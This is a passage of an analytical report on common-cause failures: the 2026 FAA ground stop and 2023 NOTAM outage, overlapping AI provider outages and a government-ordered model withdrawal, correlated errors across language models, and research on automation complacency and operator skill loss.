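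Finding the source took hours. An FAA employee helped trace the trouble to El Dorado, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop*. L3Harris blocked traffic from that site and from a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, where it had replaced equipment about three weeks earlier. Technicians also switched off a broadcasting function on about 60 similar devices. Flights resumed at 8:15 p.m.

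Airlines took much longer to recover because their aircraft and crews were in the wrong places. NDTV Profit's *One Router, Over 9,000 Canceled Flights* (2026) reports that Delta, United and American each cancelled about a quarter of their Saturday flights, and JetBlue nearly 45%. The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue* (2026) puts the total at more than 18,000 cancelled flights and 1.5 million disrupted passengers. The FAA counted 12,462 cancellations on Friday alone, but cautioned that the ground stop did not directly cause all of them.

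### Why a remote site could stop the country

L3Harris did the work on a Friday afternoon because nobody expected it to cause much disruption. The FAA usually schedules maintenance at major facilities for the night, but allows it during the day at remote sites. Duffy told senators that his department had expected El Dorado to have little or no effect on national airspace, as KSL's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed to prevent air traffic control* reports. But El Dorado was connected to the same network as the en-route centres, so its remote location made no difference to a flood of messages.

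Officials said L3Harris had installed the same kind of device at least 68 times without trouble, but that record is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. If one installation in 23 were dangerous, there would still be about a 5% chance of 68 going well in a row. The programme involves more than 3,600 such replacements, so even one bad installation in 1,000 would mean three or four failures.

The network had failed in a similar way before. In November 2009, a replacement router at the FAA's Salt Lake City hub contained a configuration error that blocked three-quarters of the routes over two connected networks. According to the FAA's review, summarised in eWeek's *FAA Issues Post-Mortem Report on Flight-Plan System Failure*, staff noticed a problem eight minutes after the replacement work began but struggled to locate it, partly because the alarms for overloaded routers did not go off. The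 failure delayed or cancelled hundreds of flights and did not involve AI. In both years, a part that L3Harris or its predecessor had installed to maintain the network spread the failure, and slow diagnosis prolonged it.

### The dispute over the cause

L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent change from copper to fibre on one circuit, and asked "the router manufacturer" to modify its software. According to Burke (2026), in *L3Harris Technologies*, Hewlett Packard Enterprise replied that its device had worked exactly as L3Harris configured it, and that the company was not the manufacturer L3Harris meant. The Wall Street Journal's sources say L3Harris had asked Cisco.

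Hewlett Packard Enterprise's chief executive, Antonio Neri, pointed to the device's multicasting feature, which sends the same message to many recipients. He said in an interview that it was switched on although this job did not require it (Burke, 2026, *CEO Antonio Neri Says HPE Circuit To Packet Device Worked ‘As Configured’*). A Cisco report seen by The Wall Street Journal similarly criticised L3Harris for placing devices at the edge of the network with a broadcasting feature enabled, although the devices were better suited to its centre. The report also found that L3Harris's delay in detecting the instability made the disruption longer.

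The government's two main witnesses emphasized different causes. Duffy called the failure "our vendor's error" and, according to MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*, said the router itself was sound. Bedford also described a bad installation and a bad configuration, but concluded that the network had a design flaw that nobody noticed until three elements coincided.

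These accounts are more compatible than the companies' arguments suggest. The fibre fault could have caused a wrongly placed broadcasting feature to produce the flood, and the old routers could then have failed to handle it. The configuration error has the most support, since both manufacturers and Duffy describe one. However, both manufacturers benefit if L3Harris is blamed. The FAA may also have a stake in the explanation, because it has a role in testing new equipment and was asking Congress for $50 billion to replace ageing systems.

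Bedford's diagnosis is more worrying because, if the network's design lets a fault at one small site reach most of the en-route centres, some other combination of faults could do the same. He said the FAA was searching the network for further design problems. Technicians have already switched off the wrong setting on the similar devices, so if that one setting was the cause, Duffy could reasonably promise that "this particular incident will not happen again".

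The mixture of old and new equipment also complicates the usual advice to use different makes. Two makes lower β when either can do the whole job alone, because a bug in one is unlikely to exist in the other. In the FAA's network, traffic had to pass through both the Juniper devices and the Cisco routers, so using two makes gave no extra protection and added a connection that could fail.

The network's logs could settle part of the dispute. Duffy said L3Harris had refused to hand them over, but L3Harris said FAA officials had been reviewing them at its headquarters since 14 November. On 2 December, Duffy asked his department's inspector general to investigate the contractor and audit the FAA's oversight. All the detailed explanations published by then came from organisations with something to lose from the findings.

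Officials still report no evidence that AI or a cyberattack was involved, and Duffy said that SMART, the FAA's new planning tool, played no role. L3Harris, the manufacturers and the FAA all say the trouble began with ordinary network equipment.

### The NOTAM failure of 2023

The FAA had last halted departures across the country in January 2023, after a human mistake damaged data in its Notice to Air Missions (NOTAM) system, which warns pilots of hazards such as runway work or birds near an airport. The system was old, and the failure did not involve AI. A person familiar with the FAA's review, quoted in Fortune's *FAA says computer failure that grounded thousands of flights was caused by*, said two people working for a contractor had altered files on the live system, against the rules. The FAA later concluded that contract workers had deleted critical files, according to Texas Public Radio's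 *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026).

When the trouble began on a Tuesday night, technicians switched to the backup, which tried to read the same damaged data and also failed. They had to shut the system down completely to restore it, and the FAA halted departures for about 90 minutes on Wednesday morning.

The 2026 flood disrupted the lines between the radar and radio sites and the people who needed them. The 2023 failure would have happened even if every line and computer had been working perfectly. The backup protected against a broken machine but not against damaged data, for which β was 100%. If damaged data accounts for a tenth of a system's total outage time, β for the whole system is at least 10%, however carefully the company separates the machines.

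Protection against bad data requires an older copy that the live system cannot alter. But an older copy lacks recent changes. A set of notices saved six hours ago, for example, will not include a runway closure from four hours ago. It is hard for a backup to be both up to date and fully independent of the live system, so the people who switch to an older copy need a way to learn what it is missing.

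### The outages of mid-November 2026

The ground stop was one of six prominent failures within several days. The Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* lists an outage of Microsoft's email before it, then failures at the bank JPMorgan Chase on the Monday after it, and at Apple, the hotel company Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA) on the Tuesday. People wondered whether all six had the same cause, which would have been a common-cause failure across seemingly unrelated organisations.

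Microsoft attributed its outage to a hidden defect that overwhelmed servers under certain loads. JPMorgan blamed an internal software bug, Apple an unspecified internal update, and the NSA a temporary problem during scheduled maintenance on an internal network not connected to the public internet. None of these explanations mentions AI, but they are too short to rule it out as a cause. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said the outages were not a cyberattack and resulted from many institutions patching and upgrading vulnerable old systems.

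Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, argued that AI was straining systems indirectly. AI can now find security flaws in enormous numbers of systems very quickly, which puts companies and agencies under pressure to patch them immediately, often all at once, though the systems were not built for such rapid change. On this view, AI could help cause an outage in a system that contains no AI. Google gave the premise some support that week when it warned that attackers were using AI to work out which flaw each software update fixed and build an attack on it. A company that waits a month to test a patch would be exposed throughout that month.

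The mechanism Warner describes is plausible, but it fits the stated causes poorly. L3Harris was replacing a copper line due to be discontinued, not rushing out a security patch, and it first attempted the El Dorado installation more than three weeks before the ground stop. The NSA described its maintenance as scheduled and routine. Microsoft's hidden defect could have existed for years. Apple's update is the easiest to reconcile with Warner's argument, but only because Apple said so little about it.

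Several experts nevertheless suspected that the incidents had a common cause. T.J. Marlin, head of Guardrail Technologies, called pure coincidence "statistically improbable" and suggested a common vendor, update or dependency, possibly AI. Marcus Rogers of Purdue University thought that six incidents across different kinds of infrastructure were becoming alarming. Herbert Lin of Stanford University considered a common agent very unlikely, though he said nobody could rule it out.

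The probability of six failures in one week depends heavily on how often such failures normally occur, and none of these experts gave a figure. Suppose that outages big enough for national news happen independently, at an average of one a week. Six or more would then fall in the same week about once in 1,700 weeks, and Marlin would have a strong case. At an average of two a week, it would happen about once in 60 weeks. Reporters were also more likely to cover a bank's outage in the days after a nationwide ground stop than in an ordinary week, so the apparent cluster may be partly due to increased news coverage.

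Rob Karas of CISA gave the closest thing to a baseline. His team compared recent network outages with those of the previous 52 weeks, and he said on 18 November that they "were up a little bit", but not significantly (MeriTalk, 2026). This is evidence against a general wave of failures, which hurried patching across the economy should produce. It is weaker evidence about the six large outages, because the count treats a failed website the same as a ground stop, and two or three large failures with a shared cause would hardly change the total. If the comparison covered only the calendar week ending 15 November, it also left out JPMorgan, Apple, Marriott and the NSA.

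Comparing the six organisations' suppliers, software and recent updates would be a much better test of a shared cause. Rogers complained that companies and agencies were releasing little information, so outsiders could not make that comparison.

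## What happens when many companies rely on the same AI providers

A refinery, a water utility and an airline may share no equipment or staff but still rely on the same AI model. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, run the most capable language models in their own or rented data centres. Customers connect to these models over the internet, often through another supplier's software, so a company may not know which model it depends on.

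A provider can fail its customers in three ways. Its service can go down for minutes or hours, it can withdraw a model for an unpredictable length of time, or the model can keep running and give many customers the same wrong answer. Customers notice an outage or a withdrawal almost immediately. They may miss a shared error for much longer, because another company that checks the answer with the same model will probably get the same result.

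### The outages of 3 September 2026

Three of the best-known AI services began failing within 80 minutes of each other on the morning of Thursday 3 September 2026. Anthropic's Claude had its first errors at about 6:23 a.m. Pacific time, and an outage began at 6:30 at Grok, from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (also called xAI), according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*. OpenAI's ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex followed at 7:43, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026).

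| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 6:23 a.m. | Several Claude models begin to return errors |
| 6:30 a.m. | Grok's outage begins |
| 7:43 a.m. | A routing error begins at OpenAI |
| 8:17 a.m. | OpenAI puts a fix in place |
| 9:16 a.m. | Claude's errors end |
| 9:55 a.m. | OpenAI marks its incident as resolved |
| About 10:05 a.m. | Grok returns |

The time of OpenAI's recovery comes from a copy of its status record, Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026). ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* gives 9:15 instead. Xinhua reports a second period of errors at OpenAI, which may partly explain the discrepancy.

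Claude failed only partially. Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), which copies Anthropic's status record, lists errors in Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. The incident still lasted nearly three hours, about a third of the 8.8 hours a year that a service with 99.9% availability would be down.

A ChatGPT outage drew more than 340,000 user reports worldwide on Downdetector, a website that collects complaints about outages. This was the service's highest total in more than a year, according to IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. The article also reports that Cursor, a coding tool that offers models from several providers, blamed its own problems that morning on Grok and Claude. Having several providers protects a customer only if one can take over another's work.

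### Whether the outages had a common cause

Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI traced Grok's failure to an outage at its "Memphis compute center" and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". It did not name the partners, but Anthropic is an obvious candidate because, according to ITPro, it had agreed in May to rent "all of the compute capacity" at Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis. Anthropic blamed only an "infrastructure issue". eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* notes that none of the companies had linked the incidents.

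The rental and the timing make it fairly likely that the Memphis outage affected both Claude and Grok, but some details complicate this explanation. Claude's errors began seven minutes before Grok's, though status pages are probably too imprecise for that to matter much. Anthropic also uses other companies' data centres, so losing Memphis might not have disabled any particular model. And if Anthropic really rents all of Colossus 1, Grok should have been running elsewhere. For the outage to affect both, either the fault reached more than one building or Grok still depended on something at Colossus 1. Anthropic could settle much of this by saying where the affected models were running.

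The evidence that OpenAI's outage shared a cause with the other two is much weaker. OpenAI attributed its outage to a routing error, meaning its systems sent users' traffic to the wrong place, and it has no publicly known connection with Memphis. A fault at a major cloud or network supplier could have disrupted all three AI companies, but there is no sign of one. ITPro found that Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no cloud downtime that day, and Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, said its network was working normally.

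These AI services failed, but nobody has reported that an AI system's decision caused the failures. The stated causes could have affected an online shop in the same way.

Suppliers can take an AI provider down. In another incident, according to OpenAI, an infrastructure supplier removed network routes during maintenance and cut off traffic between OpenAI's services. The supplier's automatic defences against hostile traffic then activated in more regions and dropped further requests. An industrial company could have had no contract with that supplier and still lost its AI service. Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research company Forrester, told ITPro that customers cannot assess this kind of concentration when providers do not explain overlapping failures.

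### How switching can overload the remaining providers

Some users on X suggested that when Claude and Grok went down, people moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. This is unproven, but the arithmetic shows that it could happen.

Suppose three equal providers each use 70% of their capacity. If one fails and all its users move to the other two in equal numbers, each of these receives an extra 35% and faces demand of 105%. More generally, if k out of N equal providers fail, and a fraction f of their users switch, the demand on each remaining provider is:

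L = u × (1 + f × k / (N − k))

Here u is the share of capacity in use beforehand. The table applies the formula to three providers at 70%.

| Providers that fail | All displaced users switch | Half switch | One in five switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 105% | 87.5% | 77% |
| Two | 210% | 140% | 98% |

If one provider fails, the other two can cope as long as no more than about 86% of its users switch to them. If two fail, as Claude and Grok did, the last one reaches its limit when about 21% of their users switch to it.

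A small overload can grow because software often resends requests that fail. Suppose a provider can handle 100 requests a second and receives 105. It rejects five, which are sent again in the next second along with 105 new ones. The provider then receives 110 requests, and 115 the second after that, even though the number of people using it has not changed. Programs can avoid this by waiting longer before each new attempt, or by giving up.

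The assumption of equal providers probably makes the theory about ChatGPT look stronger than it is. Suppose one provider has a capacity of 800 units and two others have 100 each, and all three are 70% full. If both small providers fail and all their users switch to the large one, its load rises only to 87.5%. If the large one fails, 560 units of demand move to two providers with a combined 60 units to spare. ChatGPT is probably much closer to the large provider, although a few customers running automated coding jobs can use as much capacity as many people chatting.

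OpenAI's explanation does not rule out overload, because a routing error can cause it. On 14 July 2026, a routing change sent too much of ChatGPT's web traffic to a small part of the available capacity and overloaded it. OpenAI (2026) says service recovered after about 40 minutes, once engineers had reversed the change. Extra users from Claude and Grok could have made a similar error worse on 3 September. But OpenAI put its fix in place at 8:17, while both rivals were still down, which suggests that the number of users was not the main problem. Extra users are a slightly more plausible explanation for the second period of errors, but no company has published traffic figures that support it.

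Switching to a backup AI provider is a weaker safeguard when many companies plan to switch to the same one. If 50 utilities share a main provider and a backup, and the main provider fails, the backup will receive all 50 at once. A utility that tests the switch alone will find that it works, but the test won't show whether the backup can handle all 50.

### Ookla's count of disruption days

The best-known figures on how often AI services fail come from Ookla, the company behind Downdetector. It analysed 3.72 million reports from US users between 1 January 2025 and 16 April 2026. Ookla counted a day as a disruption day for a service if the service received more than ten times its median daily number of reports for the whole period (Advanced Television, *AI risk surface has shifted*, 2026).

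Ookla found six disruption days across ChatGPT, Claude, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot in the first quarter of 2025, 16 in the fourth quarter, and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of those 51, Gemini for seven, Copilot for three and ChatGPT for two. Two services disrupted on the same date count as two days.

Growth in the number of users may explain much of the increase. Claude received almost no reports until mid-July 2025, so about 195 of the 471 days in the study were close to zero. The median is the 236th-lowest day, which for Claude was probably one of the quietest days after July, when it still had far fewer users than in 2026. If the median were 20 reports, for example, a day in 2026 with 201 reports would count as a disruption, even if Claude had become so popular that 150 reports a day were normal.

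The opposite can happen with ChatGPT, which had many users throughout the period. With a median of 2,000 daily reports, an outage that produced 15,000 complaints would not count. Ookla's figures therefore cannot show that Claude was about 20 times less reliable than ChatGPT. ChatGPT seems to have improved, because its median number of daily reports was lower in April 2026 than a year earlier, although people may have become less inclined to complain.

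User reports are a particularly poor guide for industrial customers. They do not give the length of an outage or the share of requests that failed. Most people complain about the website, but a plant's software usually connects through an API, the interface that lets one program use another, and either can fail while the other works. A plant that wants to know how often it would lose its AI service needs to record its own failed requests.

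Luke Kehoe, Ookla's lead analyst, told Broadband Breakfast (*Ookla*, 2026) that AI is a deeper single point of failure than cloud computing alone, because a customer takes on the AI provider's risks as well as the cloud company's. The customer needs both services to be running, so their downtimes roughly add up.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The same day, Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it was disabling both models for all customers.

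Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model. Fable 5 was available to the public with safeguards, while Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards removed, went to a more limited group. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the government did not order a complete shutdown. Anthropic shut the models down for everyone to make sure it complied, instead of trying to separate customers by nationality. An American utility with only American staff therefore lost access even though the order did not cover it.

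Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department. The law firm's account in the National Law Review (2026) calls the order the first known use of US export controls against a particular advanced AI model on national security grounds.

Anthropic said the government was worried about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that could help people find security flaws in software. It said the demonstration it reviewed had found only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find, though the company had an obvious commercial interest in saying so. Anthropic also said the government had given only verbal evidence and no details of its concern, so outsiders had little basis for judging whether the order was justified.

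Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, so most customers had something to switch to. An office that uses a model to summarise documents might switch in a few minutes. A plant that had tested Fable 5 for sorting alarms would need to repeat the tests, because a different model may rank the same alarms differently. The National Law Review article warns that validation procedures or industry regulations may require a review before a company changes models. It also advises companies to look for hidden connections, since some software automatically adopts a provider's latest model. A company with such software might have started depending on Fable 5 without deciding to.

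Anthropic promised to restore access as soon as possible. Its status record for 3 September lists errors in Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, so it was offering successors to both models within 12 weeks. Fable 5 may have returned much sooner. But on the evening of 12 June, customers could not know whether to wait a day or begin weeks of testing on a replacement. Customers rarely face that choice in an outage, because engineers can usually fix the fault.

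Backups that help in an outage may also be useless if the AI model is withdrawn. A company can often rent the same model through two cloud companies, which protects it if one has a technical fault. An order against the model removes it from both, so β in the beta-factor model is 100% for this cause. A model from another AI company would have been a better backup in June. But Anthropic argued that the government's standard, applied across the industry, would stop nearly all new releases of advanced models. If that is even partly right, an older model is a safer backup than a competitor's newest one.

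### When every customer gets the same wrong answer

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed mathematically that competing firms can make worse decisions overall if they all adopt the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than the people it replaces. Their main example is hiring. Decisions can get worse in this way without an outage or a sudden change in conditions.

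In a simplified example, two firms each hire one person from a group with a single outstanding candidate, choosing in random order. Each firm's own evaluator recognises this candidate 65% of the time, independently of the other's. An algorithm does so 80% of the time. When an evaluator or the algorithm misses the candidate, it ranks them too low for either firm to hire.

If both firms use their own evaluators, one of them hires the candidate unless both evaluators miss. The probability of a hire is 1 − 0.35², or about 88%, so each firm has a 44% chance of hiring the candidate. If both use the algorithm, the probability of a hire falls to 80%, or 40% for each firm, because neither firm hires the candidate when the algorithm misses.

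If both firms use the algorithm, each has a 40% chance, and a firm that went back to its evaluator would lower its own chance to 39%. A firm whose rival used an evaluator would raise its chance from 44% to 54% by using the algorithm. Each firm therefore does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither used it.

Power stations and refineries are not competing for one outstanding candidate, so the result does not carry over to them directly. But sharing a model also deprives them of a second judgement that can be right when the first is wrong. If two neighbouring utilities use the same model to interpret a disturbance and it is wrong, their control rooms may only confirm the mistake when they call each other.

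Using models from different companies should restore some of this independence, but less than one might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models using results from two public sets of tests and a CV-screening task. On the multiple-choice questions, they counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Looking only at errors matters because two good models agree most of the time by being right.

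On one set of tests, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree only a third of the time. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer or with the same basic design, and between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Shashwat Goel and colleagues reported a similar trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), using a measure that also accounts for the probability each model assigns to each answer.

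Shared errors make it riskier for a plant to ask two models and act only when they agree. Suppose each model is wrong on 10% of four-option questions. If their errors are independent, both are wrong 1% of the time and agree on the same wrong answer 0.33% of the time. Now suppose that when one is wrong, the other is also wrong half the time, and that when both are wrong, they give the same answer 60% of the time. The plant would then act on a shared wrong answer 3% of the time, nine times as often. The 60% figure does not measure how often two models are wrong together, so the 50% rate used here is an assumption.

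Some of the agreement may also have a fairly innocent explanation. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, although capable models are more likely to choose those that are closer to correct. If the official answer to a question is itself wrong, good models that answer correctly will appear to share an error. The agreement still matters to industry, because a real fault can also have a plausible wrong explanation. At Texas City, for example, an operator could reasonably have taken a falling level reading to mean that the column was emptying.

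Multiple-choice tests also differ greatly from the work of a control room. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues studied thousands of open-ended requests and found that different models often gave strikingly similar responses. This extends the finding beyond tests with fixed options, but such requests often have no single correct answer, so similar responses are not necessarily a fault. A more useful experiment for industry would give several models the readings from real plant upsets and compare their mistakes.

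### A few good systems or many weaker ones

There is a good argument for sharing a provider. A large provider can afford more testing than a small supplier, and a fault found at one plant can be fixed at all the others. Shared use also builds up experience quickly. A hundred copies of a controller run for a total of 876,000 hours in a year. If they just met HSE's benchmark of one failure in 100,000 hours, they would fail about nine times in that year, which is often enough to check them against it. A single controller, like the one at Yokkaichi, runs for only 8,760 hours in a year, which is too short for that check.

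Whether the greater accuracy of a shared system outweighs the risk of many plants failing at once depends on how the harm grows with the number of failures. Suppose 100 plants face the same unusual event. If each has its own system with a 5% chance of misjudging it, and the errors are independent, five plants on average get it wrong. If all 100 share a system with a 1% chance, the average is one. If each mistake does about the same harm, such as spoiling a batch of product, the shared system causes one-fifth as much harm on average.

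But when the shared system is wrong, it is wrong at all 100 plants at once. Suppose the plants are power stations and the grid can lose 15 of them without a blackout. With separate systems, more than 15 stations respond wrongly to the same event about once in 27,000 events. With the shared system, this happens once in 100 events, so it causes far more blackouts even though it makes far fewer mistakes.

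The example favors separate systems by assuming that their errors are independent. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption in 1986, without AI, by having programmers at two universities separately write 27 versions of the same program. In a million tests, several versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their errors were independent, probably because people find the same cases difficult. A hundred small suppliers might therefore make the same mistakes more often than the example assumes, particularly if many of them build on the same AI model.

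The argument that shared models benefit from more operating experience also has limits. A hundred plants running the same model for a year will reveal many ordinary faults, but they may never encounter the rare event that confuses the model at every plant. If the provider replaces the model after three months, some of that experience may no longer apply. Sharing makes most sense for work in which mistakes stay local and the version rarely changes, and much less sense for decisions that many plants on one grid will make at the same moment.

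### Whether industrial plants have stopped

No company or news organisation that described the September outages or the June withdrawal reported that an industrial plant stopped as a result. OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, lists consumers as the people affected and says reports mention no physical harm. This evidence is weak, partly because an AI system generated the entry and partly because a plant whose staff worked without an AI assistant for three hours would have little reason to tell a reporter.

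A better reason to think the effect on plants was small is that the AI they are known to use is specialised. Yokogawa's controllers and Evonik's models are not general-purpose language models like Claude, Grok or ChatGPT.

Plants are more likely to adopt language models for office work, such as searching manuals, drafting maintenance orders or summarising the last shift's log. A three-hour outage would usually only delay this work. It could matter more during an upset if an operator relied on the model to find the right procedure and no longer knew where to look without it.

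## Why operators who only monitor lose attention and skill

Long before language models existed, Bainbridge (1983) explained in *Ironies of Automation* how operators of industrial plants and aircraft with conventional automation could forget where to look for a procedure. She argued that automation takes over the routine work and leaves people to monitor it and handle rare faults. They need practice for both jobs, and the routine work used to provide it.

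Later experiments support her claim about attention more strongly than her claim about skill. Most of them tested students, pilots or doctors, so the results may not apply directly to operators in a refinery or a grid control room.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge began with designers who regard operators as unreliable and try to remove them from the process. These designers still leave operators the tasks that nobody has worked out how to automate. The tasks may have little to do with each other, and the designers may have given little thought to helping operators do them.

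When automation fails and operators have to control the process by hand, an experienced operator can bring it to a new level smoothly with a few actions, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. Bainbridge held that operators lose their sense of timing without practice, so someone who has watched a screen for years may perform like a beginner. That person can't easily tell whether a swing in the reading comes from a fault in the plant or from too large an adjustment, and there probably is a fault, since an operator had to take over.

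The operator also has to work out what went wrong. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, for which classroom teaching is a poor substitute. To diagnose a fault, operators need an up-to-date picture of the plant as well. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing. A sudden failure may leave no time for that, and at Texas City the explosion came six minutes after the relief valves opened.

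Bainbridge cited research in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if very little happened on it. A company therefore needs alarms to alert operators to problems, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails, as one did at Texas City. Making operators write down the readings does not ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy numbers without taking in what they mean.

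Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose 100 litres a minute flow into a tank, and a controller keeps the level steady by letting 100 litres a minute out. If the tank starts to leak 20 litres a minute, the controller partly closes the outlet valve until only 80 litres a minute flow through it, and the level stays on target. The level begins to fall only when the leak exceeds 100 litres a minute and the valve is fully shut, so an operator who watches the level sees nothing wrong until then. Bainbridge wanted automation to also report unusual movements, such as the valve's steady closing here.

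Even an operator who notices something odd may be unable to judge it. If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people, operators cannot check each decision as it is made. They can only judge whether the results look acceptable. The operators at Yokkaichi who phoned to ask whether they should stop the AI controller were in this position. Bainbridge recommended that the computer use methods its operators can follow, even if other methods are more efficient. This advice is hard to apply to a controller that learned its method by trial and error.

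### How steady automation dulls attention

In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) tested whether people stop watching automation that behaves consistently. Twenty-four adults used a simple computer flight simulation. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick and pumped fuel between tanks, while a program that used no AI monitored four gauges and corrected faults. When the program missed a fault, the participant had ten seconds to catch it.

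Sixteen faults occurred in each ten-minute block. For half the participants, the program caught the same number in every block, either 14 or 9. For the others, it alternated between 14 in one block and 9 in the next. After the fourth block, participants with the alternating program caught more than 80% of the faults it missed, while those with the consistent program caught far fewer. The two groups differed significantly in every block except the first.

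Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported the same pattern from two experiments with 40 participants. The gap became substantial after about 20 minutes. When participants had only the gauges to watch, they caught the failures very efficiently, however consistent the program was. This suggests that people with other work to do moved their attention to the tasks that needed it, which is a more ordinary explanation than the character flaw implied by the paper's term, complacency.

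The instructions in the 1992 experiment probably encouraged this. The researchers told participants to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, though they also warned them that the program could miss faults. Both groups received the same instructions, so the instructions cannot explain the difference between them, but they may have lowered everyone's detection rate. Control rooms are similar, since companies often automate one task so that the operator can attend to others.

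Surprisingly, detection rates did not differ significantly between participants whose program consistently left them seven faults per block and those whose program consistently left them two. Frequent failures alone were apparently not enough to keep people alert.

In the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the program off without telling anyone. The people who had used the consistent program began to catch more faults, but never caught up with the others. This is the more worrying result for industry, because an inattentive operator does little damage while the automation works. Suppose a program catches 990 of 1,000 faults and the operator catches 30% of the remaining ten, so seven get through. An alert operator working alone who caught 80% would miss 200, so the automation is worth having. But if the program stops and the operator still catches only 30%, 700 faults get through.

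The problem could be worse or milder in a plant than in the experiment. The experiment's program missed a fault every few minutes, while an industrial controller may run for years without failing. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that complacency would also limit performance with automation that was 99% reliable or better, but they did not test this. Their sessions lasted 30 minutes, far less than a shift. But a furnace operator has much stronger reasons to check than their participants, who had little at stake.

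In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research and concluded that experts become complacent too and that simple practice does not overcome complacency. They also described automation bias, in which people follow a machine's bad advice or fail to act because it gave no warning. According to their review, training and instructions cannot prevent this bias, and it affects teams as well as individuals. A company therefore should not count on a second person in the control room to catch what the first one missed.

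### What people lose when the machine decides

An operator may be looking at the right display and still be slow to take over. In a 1995 study by Endsley and Kiris, students made navigation decisions with help from an expert system, a form of AI that follows rules taken from specialists. When the system failed, students with a poorer grasp of the situation took longer to decide. Endsley and Kiris called this being out of the loop, and attributed it partly to people passively receiving answers instead of working them out.

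These students had no second task competing for their attention, so their problem differs from the one Parasuraman found. Participants who kept more control over the decisions understood better what was happening. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, tested more ways of dividing the work between people and automation, using 30 people and a control task with changing conditions. People recovered less well from an automation failure if they had played no part in carrying out the actions before it.

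Linda Onnasch led a meta-analysis in 2014 that combined 18 experiments of this kind. Each compared at least two degrees of automation. The researchers ranked these from less to more automated, ranked the results in the same way, and measured how well the two orders matched with a statistic called Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Tau runs from +1, when the orders match completely, to −1, when one is the reverse of the other. With three degrees of automation, for example, there are three pairs to compare. If performance rises with automation in two of those pairs and falls in the third, tau is (2 − 1) / 3, or about +0.33. The meta-analysis averaged tau across the experiments.

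| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average tau with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that participants reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation thus tended to go with better results in normal operation and worse results after a breakdown. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. But tau only describes the order of the results, so a company deciding whether to automate can't tell from an average of −0.34 whether people took one second longer to respond or lost control entirely.

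The meta-analysis also suggests that the danger increases when automation goes beyond giving people information and also chooses or recommends an action. Six of the experiments compared these two levels of automation, but only two of them measured performance after a breakdown. Tau for those two was −0.90. The idea is plausible, but two experiments from closely related research teams are weak evidence for it.

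If the boundary is real, advisory systems that recommend a response carry more risk than those that only warn. Operators at the Port Arthur refinery still have to choose how to respond to a warning, but an operator who follows Evonik's recommendations can make every change personally and still get little practice at choosing one. Bainbridge similarly worried that people who follow a computer's advice would react more slowly than people who had worked out the steps themselves, and would get no practice in thinking.

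### The dispute over plant operators

The strongest objection to the lumberjack effect comes from Jamieson and Skraaning, who work with control-room staff. Their paper, *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. Two of those four used military personnel whose expertise did not fully match the task. Of the other two, the one with air traffic controllers showed no loss after a breakdown, and the one with airline pilots did not measure it.

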